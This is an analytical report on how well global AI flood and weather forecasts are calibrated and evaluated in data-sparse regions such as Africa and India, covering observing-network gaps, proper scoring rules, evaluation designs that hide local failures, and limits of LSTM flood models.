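# Calibration and Accountability of Global AI Forecasts in Regions with Sparse Data

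## Why global forecasts are hardest to trust where data are scarce

A global forecaster is a single prediction system that learns from the pooled records of many countries and then makes forecasts for the whole world. Such systems now forecast floods, weather and crop yields, often for places that supplied little or none of the data used to build them. A district officer in Chad can look up a flood forecast for a river that nobody has ever measured, and it looks much like a forecast for the Rhine. Whether it deserves the same trust is a statistical question. If the forecast fails, there is also the question of who is responsible, because the developer, the national weather service and the aid agency that acted on it may all have contributed to the outcome.

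### How one model serves many places

Forecasters used to fit a separate model to each place. A hydrologist would adjust a model of one catchment until its simulated streamflow closely matched years of measurements, which was impossible where no measurements existed. A global AI model uses one set of parameters everywhere. It uses a description of each place and its recent weather, and treats places with similar descriptions alike, so what it learned from a steep, wet catchment in Norway shapes its forecast for a similar one in Papua New Guinea.

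*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's flood model, which learned how weather turns into streamflow from 5,680 stream gauges and now covers more than 80 countries. Weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis that combines observations with a physical model to reconstruct past weather on a grid. ERA5 has a value for every grid cell on Earth, so gaps in the observations appear as errors rather than blanks. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) traces ERA5's known biases in African rainfall to inadequate observational coverage.

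Crop models transfer patterns in a similar way. A model might learn from American county statistics how heat, rain and the greenness seen by satellites relate to the maize harvest. It can then estimate yields in a country that publishes no district figures. The estimate is good only if the same relationship holds there, and checking that requires local harvest figures.

### The unequal record

Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a stream gauge. Nearing and colleagues find a strong correlation between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) and how much streamflow data it makes public. They use total GDP, so part of the correlation may reflect that large countries have more rivers to measure. Still, the countries most exposed to floods tend to have the shortest records.

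Hydrologists call a catchment an ungauged basin when it has no streamflow record that could be used to train, calibrate or check a model. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences made prediction in such basins its central problem for the decade from 2003 to 2012. At the end of the decade it concluded, in a passage Nearing and colleagues quote, that most of the success had come "in gauged rather than in ungauged basins", to the particular disadvantage of developing countries.

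The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, sets the standard for weather stations through the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON). According to the European observing programme EUCOS, each country should have surface stations no more than 200 kilometres apart that report pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where it applies, snow depth every hour. Upper-air stations, which send up balloons, can be 500 kilometres apart and report every twelve hours, according to WMO's *Africa Increases Designation of GBON Stations*.

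In the second quarter of 2025, 29% of WMO's members met the standard for surface observations, 12% met the upper-air standard and 9% met both, according to WMO's *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025). No least developed country complied fully, although the number of compliant stations in those countries had risen from 21 to 71 in two years. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) is a UN fund that pays for stations in poorer countries. Its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) finds that 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations in least developed countries and small island states report to standard. It finds seven reporting surface stations across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, presumably counting only those that meet the standard. These figures are based on a WMO baseline and may not include the newest stations.

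WMO maps GBON compliance country by country but gives percentages only for its membership as a whole. A count by region does exist for an older network with an easier task, the surface network of the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), whose stations owe one climate report a month. Its network manager, Oakley, in *GCOS Surface Network (GSN) GCOS Upper Air Network (GUAN) Network Performance Summary*, gives these results for 2023:

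| WMO region | Stations | Sent all 12 monthly reports | Sent none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 155 | 23% | 38% |
| Asia | 258 | 82% | 8% |
| South America | 101 | 70% | 25% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 178 | 83% | 1% |
| South-West Pacific | 151 | 68% | 14% |
| Europe | 138 | 80% | 9% |

The share of African stations that sent nothing also rose, from an average of 26% in 2011–2017 to 37% in 2018–2023.

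More recent figures for Europe and part of the Pacific count reports received, which is a less strict test than requiring a complete year of reports from every station. Germany's weather service received 90.1% of the reports due from Europe in 2025, according to DWD's *Activities of Lead Centre for GCOS Networks for the WMO RA VI* (2026). For 17 Pacific countries and territories, GCOS (2026) recorded 246 of 480 expected reports, or 51%, between April 2025 and March 2026.

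Much of Africa's gap in weather data comes from the loss of stations. The continent has less than a third of the weather stations it once had, Eos (2025) reports, and Germany alone has more reporting surface stations than all of Africa. Uganda went from about 500 stations after independence in the 1960s to fewer than 100 by 2001. In Rwanda, the number of active stations fell from more than 50 to fewer than 10 during and after the 1994 genocide, and coverage took nearly 15 years to recover. The remaining stations are concentrated in cities and along roads, away from most farms. Money for new equipment solves only part of the problem, since WMO reports that 43% of its African members have little or no capacity to maintain and calibrate the instruments they own. Later investment also can't recover observations from the missing years, so anyone who needs data for those years has to use reanalysis,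 which is the output of a model.

A station listed as silent may still be recording. Zagreb's station kept observing after the 2020 earthquake, but DWD lists it as silent because Croatia's weather service is still repairing breaks in its series. Italy, a wealthy country, delivered 23% of its reports in 2025. Stations read by hand often cannot meet GBON's hourly schedule, however careful the readings. All these figures therefore measure what reaches the international record, and some countries hold more data than they share. This makes little difference to a global forecaster, because it learns from the shared record.

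### What a reliable forecast is

If a system forecasts a 30% chance of flooding on a hundred occasions and floods follow on about thirty of them, it is calibrated at that level, meaning that the stated probability matches the observed frequency.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If rain falls on 30% of April days in some town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day in April will be well calibrated but of no use to anyone choosing a day to spray a field. This forecaster is only repeating the climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes for that place and season. The forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to tell the occasions when an event will happen from those when it will not. A system can also have discrimination without calibration. If it gives 90% before every flood and 60% before every false alarm, it separates the two perfectly, but its probabilities are badly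 wrong.

Skill measures improvement over a stated reference forecast, often climatology. The usual formula is one minus the ratio of the system's average error to the reference's, so zero means the system is no better than the reference and a negative value means it is worse. Climatology needs a long local record, so in a place without one, the reference is also an estimate.

The error measure must give forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p but announces q. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. When p = 0.3, announcing 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while announcing 0% gives only 0.30, so forecasters do better by exaggerating. If the difference is squared, the expected penalty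 becomes (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the squared penalty from yes-or-no events to quantities such as millimetres of rain. Let F(z) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, and let y be the outcome that occurs. The observation, drawn in the same way, is a step: 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves:

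CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

Here 1(z ≥ y) is the step, the integral runs over all values of z, and a lower score is better. The score is in the units of the forecast, and a forecast of a single value scores its absolute error. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 12 mm scores 1 mm if 6 mm falls and 4 mm if 12 mm falls. A narrower forecast, spread evenly between 4 and 8 mm, scores a third of a millimetre in the first case and about 5.3 mm in the second. A narrow forecast therefore has a better CRPS only as long as the outcomes keep landing near it.

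Nath and colleagues separate a forecast system's miscalibration from its discrimination by comparing its raw CRPS with the CRPS it would have after ideal recalibration, the statistical correction of its output against observations. Miscalibration is the difference between those two scores, and discrimination is the difference between the recalibrated score and climatology's. In an invented example where lower scores are better, climatology scores 2.0 mm, the raw forecast 2.1 mm and the recalibrated forecast 1.6 mm. Miscalibration is then 0.5 mm and discrimination 0.4 mm, so the raw forecast does slightly worse than climatology even though it contains real information about which days will be wet. A weather service with good local records could recalibrate the forecast and raise its skill from −5% to 20%. A service without them has only the raw forecast and may be unable to tell that the historical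 average would do better.

### How a new place can differ from the training data

A place is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, and the kind of difference decides what goes wrong with the forecast.

The inputs in a region with sparse data may differ from those the model was trained on. For example, a flood model trained mostly on humid catchments may be applied to a desert one. This can cause errors because the model learns how rainfall relates to river flow only for the kinds of catchment in its training data, and it extrapolates to others. Satellites and weather models supply the inputs nearly everywhere, so an analyst can at least notice unfamiliar inputs without any local river measurements.

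Outcomes may be more or less common in a new region even if the signs that accompany them are the same. Suppose a certain pattern of rain is nine times as likely on a flood day as on any other day, in every country. Where floods occur on 10% of wet-season days, seeing the pattern raises the chance of a flood to 50%. Where they occur on 2% of days, the same pattern raises it to only about 16%. A model trained in the first country and used unchanged in the second will still forecast 50% when the pattern appears. The model is then poorly calibrated, although its discrimination is unchanged because the pattern still separates flood days from other days equally well. A fair estimate of the local flood frequency would be enough to correct the calibration.

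The hardest case is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Two similar-looking catchments may receive the same storm, but an upstream dam that the model has no data on holds back the water in one of them. Two fields may look equally green from space, but one yields half as much grain because its farmer sows a different variety. Inspecting the inputs won't reveal the problem, and knowing the average frequency of floods or the average harvest corrects only part of the error. Detecting this kind of shift requires local records that pair inputs with outcomes. Places can differ in all these ways at once, and a wrong forecast does not by itself show which difference caused the error.

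### How a good average hides a local failure

Developers usually report reliability as one figure for the whole test set. A common choice is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the system's forecast intervals. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

A forecasting system can meet its overall coverage target while failing badly at sites with little data, because slight overcoverage at many sites can offset severe undercoverage at a few. Suppose a system's 90% intervals are tested at 1,000 sites, with 100 forecasts at each. At 950 well-observed sites, the intervals contain 92% of outcomes (87,400 of 95,000). At the other 50, they contain 52% (2,600 of 5,000). Overall coverage is exactly 90% (90,000 of 100,000), so the system passes. But at those 50 sites, outcomes fall outside the interval 48% of the time instead of 10%, so someone there who plans for the edge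 of the range will face outcomes outside it almost five times as often as expected.

In the example, the poorly observed sites have as many observations as the rest, which is generous. If each had a tenth as many, which is closer to what sparse means, overall coverage would rise to about 91.8% with the same forecasts. Overall coverage looks better when there are fewer measurements from the sites where the forecasts fail.

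Sites with no observations do not count toward the reported coverage. Suppose the 1,000 test sites make up 5% of the places the system serves, in line with the few per cent of watersheds that have gauges. If coverage at the other 95% were 52%, worldwide coverage would be 53.9%, but the developer would still correctly report 90% for the test sites. Without further assumptions, the test result is compatible with any worldwide coverage from 4.5% to 99.5%.

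## Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

Google publishes simulated flows for more than a million places on the world's rivers, using a model trained on records from about 16,000 gauges. Roughly 98% of those places therefore have no training record to compare the model with. All evidence about forecast quality there comes from tests on rivers with gauges, so the design of those tests matters as much as the scores.

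### How Google's river model works

The model forecasts the average flow at the outlet of a catchment for each of the next seven days. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which uses 92 fixed attributes to represent each catchment, including elevation, slope, soil, forest, lakes, reservoirs, long-term rainfall, population and GDP. The rest of the input is daily weather, averaged over the catchment, for the past year and the next seven days.

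The model takes weather data from four products. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and GraphCast provide forecasts, while a NASA satellite product and an American analysis of rain gauges cover only past rainfall. A small neural network converts each product into a common format, and the model averages whatever is available that day, so it can still make a forecast when satellite data is missing.

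The core of the model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which works through the days in order and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each day to the next. One day's step looks like this:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

Here c is the memory, g is new information from the day's inputs, and h is the output that the rest of the model uses. Each day the network computes new values between 0 and 1 for three gates, f, i and o. The forget gate f sets how much of yesterday's memory remains, the input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes on. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A hydrologist can think of the memory as the water held in soil, snow and aquifers, although the meaning of each number comes from training rather than from a hydrologist's choice.

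After the model processes a year of past weather, its memory reflects how wet the catchment is now. The model then steps through the seven forecast days and gives a probability distribution of flow for each. Each distribution is a mixture of asymmetric Laplace distributions, which can have a longer tail on one side and so allow for flows far above the most likely value. The forecasts are in millimetres per day over the catchment. One millimetre per day over 1,000 square kilometres is a million cubic metres of water a day, or about 11.6 cubic metres per second. Google's public Flood Hub website shows only the median of each distribution, according to Google Research's *Our Models*.

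Google trains the network to give high probability to the flows that gauges recorded. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability density. This strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but only at the gauges in the training set. The model takes no live river measurements as input. In Google's tests, a "gauged" river is one whose past record was used to train the model.

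Since the 2024 version, Google has nearly tripled the number of training gauges from 5,680, added GraphCast's forecasts and replaced the network's structure. The old version used one LSTM for past weather and another for the forecast days, and switching between them sometimes caused a jump in the forecast that did not reflect a change in the river. Most of the new gauges come from Caravan, an open collection that pools national datasets. Cohen and colleagues single out the national contributions from Denmark, Chile, Iceland, Israel, Switzerland and Spain. None of these countries is in Africa or South Asia, so much of the growth was probably in countries that already had good records.

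### The 2024 test against GloFAS

A study by Nearing and colleagues in *Nature* established the model's reputation. They divided their gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine, and predicted flows for the tenth, repeating this until every gauge had predictions from a model trained without its record. They also split the data by time, leaving at least a year between training and test periods.

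The benchmark was the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which ECMWF operates for the European Commission. GloFAS simulates runoff and the flow of water through river channels on a grid of about 5 km. Its developers tune it to gauge records where these exist and use settings from similar catchments elsewhere. Re-tuning it ten times would have taken too much computing, so GloFAS was still tuned to some gauges whose records were withheld from the AI model, which favours GloFAS in the comparison.

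The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that were right) and recall (the share of floods that had an alert). A five-year flood has a return period of five years, which means a river has a 20% chance of reaching that level in any year. In same-day forecasts of two-year floods, the AI model scored higher than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. For floods with return periods of up to five years, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates.

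For five-year floods, the AI model's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. The average for GloFAS ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. The AI model had no statistically significant advantage in Africa for one-year floods, or in Asia for five-year and ten-year floods. The AI model was ahead in every other combination of continent and return period.

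An F1 of 0.21 is low in absolute terms. If precision and recall were equal, about four in five alerts would be false and about four in five floods would be missed. Nearing and colleagues conclude that AI has raised forecast skill in Africa to the level available in Europe. That is a real gain, but the European standard is modest, since GloFAS scores only 0.32 there for five-year floods. A complete gauge record from 1984 to 2021 also contains only seven or eight five-year floods, so the score for a single river is imprecise even where the continental average is sound.

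### Why a withheld gauge is an easy stand-in

Withholding gauges at random for testing leaves nearby gauges in the training set. A withheld gauge on the Danube, for example, may have others upstream and downstream that record nearly the same flow. An unmeasured river in a country that shares no data has no such gauges for the model to learn from.

A withheld-region test, which keeps every observation from a continent or climate zone out of training, is closer to that situation. Nearing and colleagues withheld each of six continents in turn, then each of 13 climate zones, and then eight groups of river systems with no water in common. They report these results only in supplementary charts of general streamflow accuracy. All the flood scores above, including those for each continent, come from the random split. The score of 0.21 for South America therefore comes from a model trained on most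 South American gauges, and it doesn't measure how the model would do on a continent with no gauges.

Even a test that withholds a region from training relies on rivers that have gauges and shared data. If agencies prefer to put gauges at accessible sites with year-round flow, the test rivers will be easier to forecast than the rest. Nearing and colleagues trained a second model to predict from catchment attributes where their flood model would perform well, and mapped the results for about a million watersheds, but that model was also trained on gauged sites.

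Comparing one global model with another doesn't solve the problem. Near Babahoyo in Ecuador, Haro-Sarango, Cachay-Salcedo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict GloFAS's own output because they had no continuous local flow record. Its one-day-ahead predictions explained 90% of the variance in the following year's GloFAS values. They stress that this result shows GloFAS's series is easy to predict, but does not show whether it matches the river's actual flow.

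### Floods by the model's own standard

Another weakness of the F1 scores is how Nearing and colleagues defined a flood. They computed one set of thresholds for each river from the observed flows and another from the modelled flows. A forecast counted as correct if the modelled flow crossed its threshold within two days of the observed flow crossing its own.

Suppose a river's true five-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second and the model halves every flow. The model's own five-year threshold is then 500, which it reaches whenever the river reaches 1,000, so its F1 score is perfect. But a bridge that floods at 900 would be under water at that point, while the model's forecast of 500 would imply that it was safe.

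The method is reasonable because nobody has an observed threshold for an ungauged river, so the only available warning is that the modelled flow is high compared with the model's other flows for that river. This can be useful, since people who live by a river often know what an unusually high flow does. However, the score measures whether the model ranks days correctly by flow, and gives little information about how much water will come.

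Tests of ECMWF's own AI river model show how much the choice of flood threshold can matter. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe the model, an LSTM that predicts a single flow for each day instead of a probability distribution. They scored its flood alerts twice, first with separate thresholds for the forecast and observed flows, then with the observed threshold for both. An alert counted as correct only if the flood occurred on the forecast day.

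| Flood size (return period) | False alarms, separate thresholds | False alarms, observed threshold | Floods caught, separate thresholds | Floods caught, observed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 15% | 58% | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 16% | 59% | 31% | 46% |
| 5 years | 14% | 63% | 14% | 35% |
| 10 years | 0% | 71% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 years | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

For five-year floods, one alert in seven is false when judged by the model's own standard, but the share rises to more than three in five when judged by the river's standard. The absence of false alerts for ten-year and twenty-year floods under separate thresholds does not show forecasting skill, because a system that never issued an alert would also have no false alerts.

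The model's ten-year and twenty-year thresholds average about 90% of the observed ones. The high false-alarm rate is therefore surprising, because a model that underestimates flows should rarely simulate a flow above an observed threshold. Perhaps most of the false alarms come from a minority of rivers where the simulated flows are far too high.

In January 2024, the river at Straimont, Belgium, peaked at 56.5 cubic metres per second, just above the observed five-year threshold of 55.1. The model forecast the flood six days ahead and came close to the right peak. But its twenty-year threshold there was about 30% too low, so it classed the peak as a flood of twenty years or more. A disaster agency that releases money at the model's twenty-year threshold would have paid out for a five-year flood.

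None of these figures is for Google's model, which may have smaller biases. The model's F1 scores cannot show whether it does, because the method used to calculate them hides such biases.

### Newer tests of the river models

Taccari and colleagues also compared AIFL with Google's 2024 model at 1,218 stations. Google's model had the higher median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, 0.62 against 0.52. This score measures how much better a forecast is than always predicting the river's average flow. On a related measure, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, AIFL did better at 43% of stations. AIFL tended to do better on small catchments and Google's model on large ones.

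This check is partly independent, since two people worked on both AIFL and the *Nature* study, and it covers only gauged rivers. AIFL had trained on earlier years of data from the stations where it was tested, because too few gauges still report for its developers to withhold entire stations as well as later years. Even with that advantage, its skill was lowest and most variable in Africa.

Google's own evaluation of its second version, by Cohen and colleagues, reports results separately for gauged and ungauged basins. Across about 1,220 test basins, the new version could forecast six days ahead in gauged basins and one day ahead in ungauged basins before it became less accurate than the old version's same-day estimate. That gap is large, although the researchers treat the versions as equivalent wherever a significance test finds no loss of skill, which is weaker than showing that they are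 equal.

In seven-day forecasts for ungauged basins, the old version and the new version without GraphCast both had a median NSE of 0.37. With GraphCast, the new version scored 0.48, compared with 0.64 in gauged basins. Better weather forecasts therefore account for the whole measured gain in ungauged basins, and the roughly 10,000 extra gauges and new network seem to have added nothing there. Withholding a basin's record also lowers the NSE of same-day estimates more with GraphCast (about 20%) than without it (about 11%).

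That reading may be too harsh, because Google tested the versions differently. It used the random tenfold split for the old version and a single set of withheld basins for the new one. In a public comment on the paper, Konold and Schulz (2026) note that random splits tend to overstate a model's skill when neighbouring basins stay in training. The new version's test may therefore have been harder, which would hide some progress. For gauged basins, progress may instead be overstated. The referee Dai Yamazaki points out that some basins may have been ungauged for the old version and gauged for the new one, so part of the six-day gain could come from adding their records.

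A more basic problem is that the evaluation does not report results for flood alerts, missed floods or errors in peak flow, although the 2024 study did score floods. Neither paper tests the forecast probabilities. The model produces a full distribution for every day, but Nearing and colleagues scored only its median and Cohen and colleagues only its mean. Konold and Schulz ask for reliability diagrams, which plot stated probabilities against observed frequencies, and for a count of how often the river exceeds the top of the forecast range. Without these results, the papers do not show whether the forecasts are calibrated on gauged or ungauged rivers.

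GraphCast's forecasts improve the timing of the modelled flow but reduce its variability, because developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. Smoother rainfall forecasts will probably lower the predicted flood peaks, especially at the longer lead times where the new version improves most.

The weather inputs are also less consistent in some places than in others. Archives of past forecasts begin only in the 2010s, so for earlier years Google substitutes ERA5-Land, a reanalysis of land-surface conditions, and assumes that its statistics resemble those of forecasts. Taccari and colleagues measured the difference in daily rainfall between ERA5-Land and ECMWF's forecasts. The difference was 4.5% of average wet-day rain in the median basin, but it exceeded 12% in the worst tenth of basins and reached 64% in one. North America and Europe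 had the most consistent data. The largest differences were more common in Africa and South America, so Google's assumption is weakest on two of the continents where it matters most.

Outside researchers can now test some of this, since Google has released its code and its archive of simulated flows. A useful test would compare archived forecasts with readings from local gauges that were not used in training. Much regional work instead trains new models or adapts existing ones. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) trains new LSTMs for a basin in southern Africa with weather inputs like Google's. This can show whether the method suits the region, but not whether Google's forecasts for the Limpopo are accurate. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) adjusts a global model to local gauges.

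### Floods larger than the model can produce

The floods that do most damage are rare, and many will exceed anything in a river's record. An LSTM has a built-in difficulty with them. In the standard design the forecast flow is a weighted sum of the network's outputs:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The tanh function and the output gate keep each h between −1 and 1. The predicted flow therefore cannot exceed b plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights, however hard it rains. This limit is set during training.

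Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, measured that ceiling on predicted flow at 73 mm per day for LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. The largest flow in the training data was 183 mm per day, so the model could not reproduce that flood or predict a larger one. Its practical limit was even lower. When given an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, the model never predicted more than 60 mm per day.

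They then replaced real storms with the rainfall that Swiss engineers use to design structures for extreme events. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by 6%. The predicted peak rose by 51% in a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model. The hybrid's behaviour is more plausible, since a larger share of the rain usually runs off once the ground is saturated.

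The ceiling explains only part of this. During one-day storms the memory was often far from full, but the input gate had closed and kept the extra rain out. Flows above 73 mm also made up only about 0.01% of the training data, so training did little to correct errors on them. A network four times as large, trained with American catchments added, did better but still reached only 110 mm in practice, although the combined data contained a flow of 299 mm.

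The Swiss figures don't carry over to Google's network, which is larger, trains on far more rivers and outputs a distribution. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. It applies a set of physical tests for river models to publicly released weights from the same line of models as Google's 2024 system. Li and colleagues increased a storm in steps up to ten times the largest in the test record. The network turned 35 mm of the 526 mm of added rain into runoff, or 7%, although the soil in the test could hold only 320 mm. A simple model that conserves water exactly turned between 56% and 100% into runoff. Li and colleagues had to feed the network partly invented inputs for an average catchment, so this is evidence about the released weights and not about the forecasts on Flood Hub. Conventional models also failed some of the tests, passing 76% of those that applied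 to them, compared with 74% for the AI models.

Baste and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an earlier American study that left the largest floods out of training. On those floods, its LSTM beat one conventional model and was only slightly worse than another. Nearing and colleagues also found that their model kept its lead over GloFAS for the rarer floods they tested, up to the ten-year level.

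That last result is weaker than it looks, because separate thresholds hide an upper limit on the model's forecasts. If a model underestimates the peak of every large flood, its own five-year and ten-year thresholds are also lower, so its forecast peaks still cross them. Alerts for moderate floods can therefore be right even when the forecast volumes are far too low. But if a 50-year storm and a 300-year storm produce nearly the same forecast, a town gets the same alert it had in an ordinary bad year when it needs a stronger one.

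### Dry rivers and dammed rivers

All the river models do worse in dry regions. Snow, vegetation and deep soil slow and even out a river's response to rain, and an LSTM can learn that slow response well. A desert river may be empty for months and then flood within hours of a storm, so the accuracy of the rainfall data limits the accuracy of its forecast. Cohen and colleagues find the highest accuracy in wet, snowy and well-vegetated catchments. In gauged basins, the new version improves most on the old in dry places. They find no such pattern in ungauged basins, where the improvement is smaller in catchments with more lakes and reservoirs.

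Li and colleagues ran the released network on two years without rain. A real river would shrink towards nothing, but the modelled one kept flowing at about 0.3 mm a day, apparently because the network had learned from rivers that never run dry. On an intermittent river, such an error would make the low-flow record unreliable, even if it had little effect on flood alerts.

Dam operators may hold back a flood or release water in dry weather, so rainfall alone does not determine the flow downstream. The model's attributes include the area and volume of upstream reservoirs, and with a gauge record it can learn roughly how a particular dam behaves. Without one, its forecasts rely on how similar dams behave. The attributes are fixed, so they omit reservoirs filled after the dataset was compiled. Google also generally does not feed the model live government data, which would include release schedules.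 Because the model receives rainfall averaged over the whole catchment, it cannot distinguish a storm above the dam from one below it.

### Flash floods learned from the news

A cloudburst can flood city streets with no river nearby, and no gauge records the flood. In 2026 Google launched a separate model for urban flash floods. It estimates the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours from the past seven days of weather, the weather forecast for those 24 hours and fixed attributes of the place. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* explains that each forecast covers an area of 20 by 20 km and that the service includes only areas with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or about 40,000 people each. The forecast cannot show which district will flood, and it excludes floods from failed dams and levees.

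Google had no measurements to train its flash-flood model on, so it built a dataset called Groundsource. It used its language model, Gemini, to extract structured records of floods from news reports around the world. Google both trains and tests the flash-flood model on these records, using separate periods and places for testing.

The method brings in cities that had no flood record of any kind. But while rivers without gauges are left out of the river model's training set, a city whose floods go unreported can enter the flash-flood data as a city without floods. Google does not mention a correction for this in its public descriptions of the flash-flood model.

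Suppose two cities each have a flash flood on 5% of days in the rainy season. Newspapers report 80% of the floods in one and 20% in the other. The data therefore show floods on 4% of days in the first city and 1% in the second. The model's inputs include measures of human activity, which may well vary with the amount of press coverage. If these inputs distinguish the cities, the model will learn to forecast 4% and 1%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated when checked against the same news reports, although the real risk in the second city is five times the forecast.

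If the model cannot tell the two cities apart, and the data include the same number of days from each, it will forecast 2.5% for both, which is half the true risk. The forecast will still look too high in the second city, where the press reports floods on only 1% of days. Recalibrating it against those reports would move it further from the true risk.

Uneven press coverage also distorts the measured precision of flood alerts. If a model issues 100 alerts in each of two cities and 60 are followed by floods in each, its true precision is 60% in both. But if the press reports 48 of those floods in the first city and 12 in the second, measured precision is 48% in the first and 12% in the second. Measured recall, by contrast, may be too high. Reporters are more likely to cover large floods, which are probably easier to forecast, and small floods that both the press and the model miss are not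 counted.

Withholding whole countries from training would not remove these errors, because the test events would still come from news reports. Fire-brigade call-outs or insurance claims could provide a separate record of floods, though cities with few journalists may also have few of these records.

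## Weather forecasts where stations are few

Flood forecasts for ungauged rivers depend heavily on the weather forecasts they use. Missing observations affect AI weather models through both the reanalysis they learn from and the description of the current atmosphere from which each forecast starts.

### How missing observations reach a forecast

ECMWF builds ERA5 in steps. An older version of its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), makes a short forecast called the first guess, and a statistical procedure then moves that guess towards the observations. For a single temperature, the correction is:

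analysis = first guess + K · (observation − first guess)

K = g² / (g² + o²)

Here g is the typical error of the first guess and o is the typical error of the observation. Suppose the first guess is 31 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a station with a typical error of 1 °C reports 28 °C. K is then 0.8, and the reanalysis value is 28.6 °C. Without the station, it would be 31 °C. The real procedure adjusts a huge number of values together and also uses satellites and distant stations, so nearly every place gets some correction. But where observations are few, ERA5 stays close to what the physical model would have produced alone, and an AI model trained on it learns the physical model's errors as if they were real weather.

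Each new forecast also needs a starting state. GraphCast takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step using its own output. Most AI models still take their starting states from an analysis that a physical model helped to produce, and errors in that analysis grow as the forecast runs. Nath and colleagues report growing evidence that AI models lose skill at least as steeply as physical models when observational coverage falls.

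A new station can improve the starting state of the next forecast, but the training archive keeps its gaps. Google partly updates what its models have learned by training the operational versions further on recent ECMWF analyses, which ties them to ECMWF's current system. Nath and colleagues cite ECMWF evidence that models with this extra training get worse when ECMWF upgrades its analysis, even though the models themselves have not changed.

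### Scoring one model against another

Developers usually test their models on ERA5 as well, using years they left out of training. The true error of a forecast has two parts:

forecast − truth = (forecast − ERA5) + (ERA5 − truth)

A test against ERA5 measures only how much a forecast differs from ERA5, not ERA5's own error. If the two are unrelated, their mean squares add up to the mean square of the forecast's true error. In an invented example, an AI model typically differs from ERA5 by 1 °C in both Germany and Chad, while ERA5 is typically wrong by 0.5 °C in Germany and 1.5 °C in Chad. The model's true error is then about 1.1 °C in Germany and 1.8 °C in Chad, but the test gives 1 °C for both. A model that corrected ERA5's error in Chad would get a worse score for doing so.

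Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, measured this effect in India. They ran seven AI models, including GraphCast, its probabilistic successor GenCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, and compared the forecasts for 2022 with readings from 458 Indian weather stations. Errors in surface temperature and wind were 15–45% larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the seven models agreed best with ERA5. Microsoft's Aurora, which was trained on data from sixteen sources, agreed best with ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts.

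Some of the extra error arises because a station measures one point, while the models forecast an average over a cell about 25 km across. Even a perfect forecast of the cell would differ from the station's reading. Gupta and colleagues do not separate this mismatch from errors in ERA5, but their result still shows that a score against ERA5 understates the error that someone at a particular place will see.

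Through the monsoon season, national rainfall totals forecast one day ahead by GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS closely followed those from India's rain gauges, with a slight excess. The excess may be due to gauge error, since wind and splashing make gauges catch too little rain. At state level, all three models forecast too many days of light rain and too few with more than 50 mm. They missed the extreme rain in Kerala in late July, and three days ahead GenCast missed most of the state's peaks. The models learned Indian rainfall from ERA5, which uses no rainfall measurements from India, so their training data there were mostly another model's estimates.

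Gupta and colleagues also tracked two cyclones that struck India in May 2021. Seven days before landfall, GenCast's forecasts suggested that neither storm would reach the country. GenCast produces an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts whose spread should show how uncertain the outcome is. Its 32 tracks lay closer together than the 50 tracks from ECMWF's physical ensemble. A narrow spread around the wrong track suggests overconfidence, but two storms are too few to judge a model's calibration.

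### Rich countries, poor countries and the choice of measure

Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, calculated the root mean square error of forecasts from six AI models for each of 231 territories and for the World Bank's four income groups. They compared existing forecasts for 2020 with ERA5 every twelve hours, up to ten days ahead, on a 1.5-degree grid. The variables were temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and geopotential at 500 hPa, a measure of the large-scale pressure pattern higher up.

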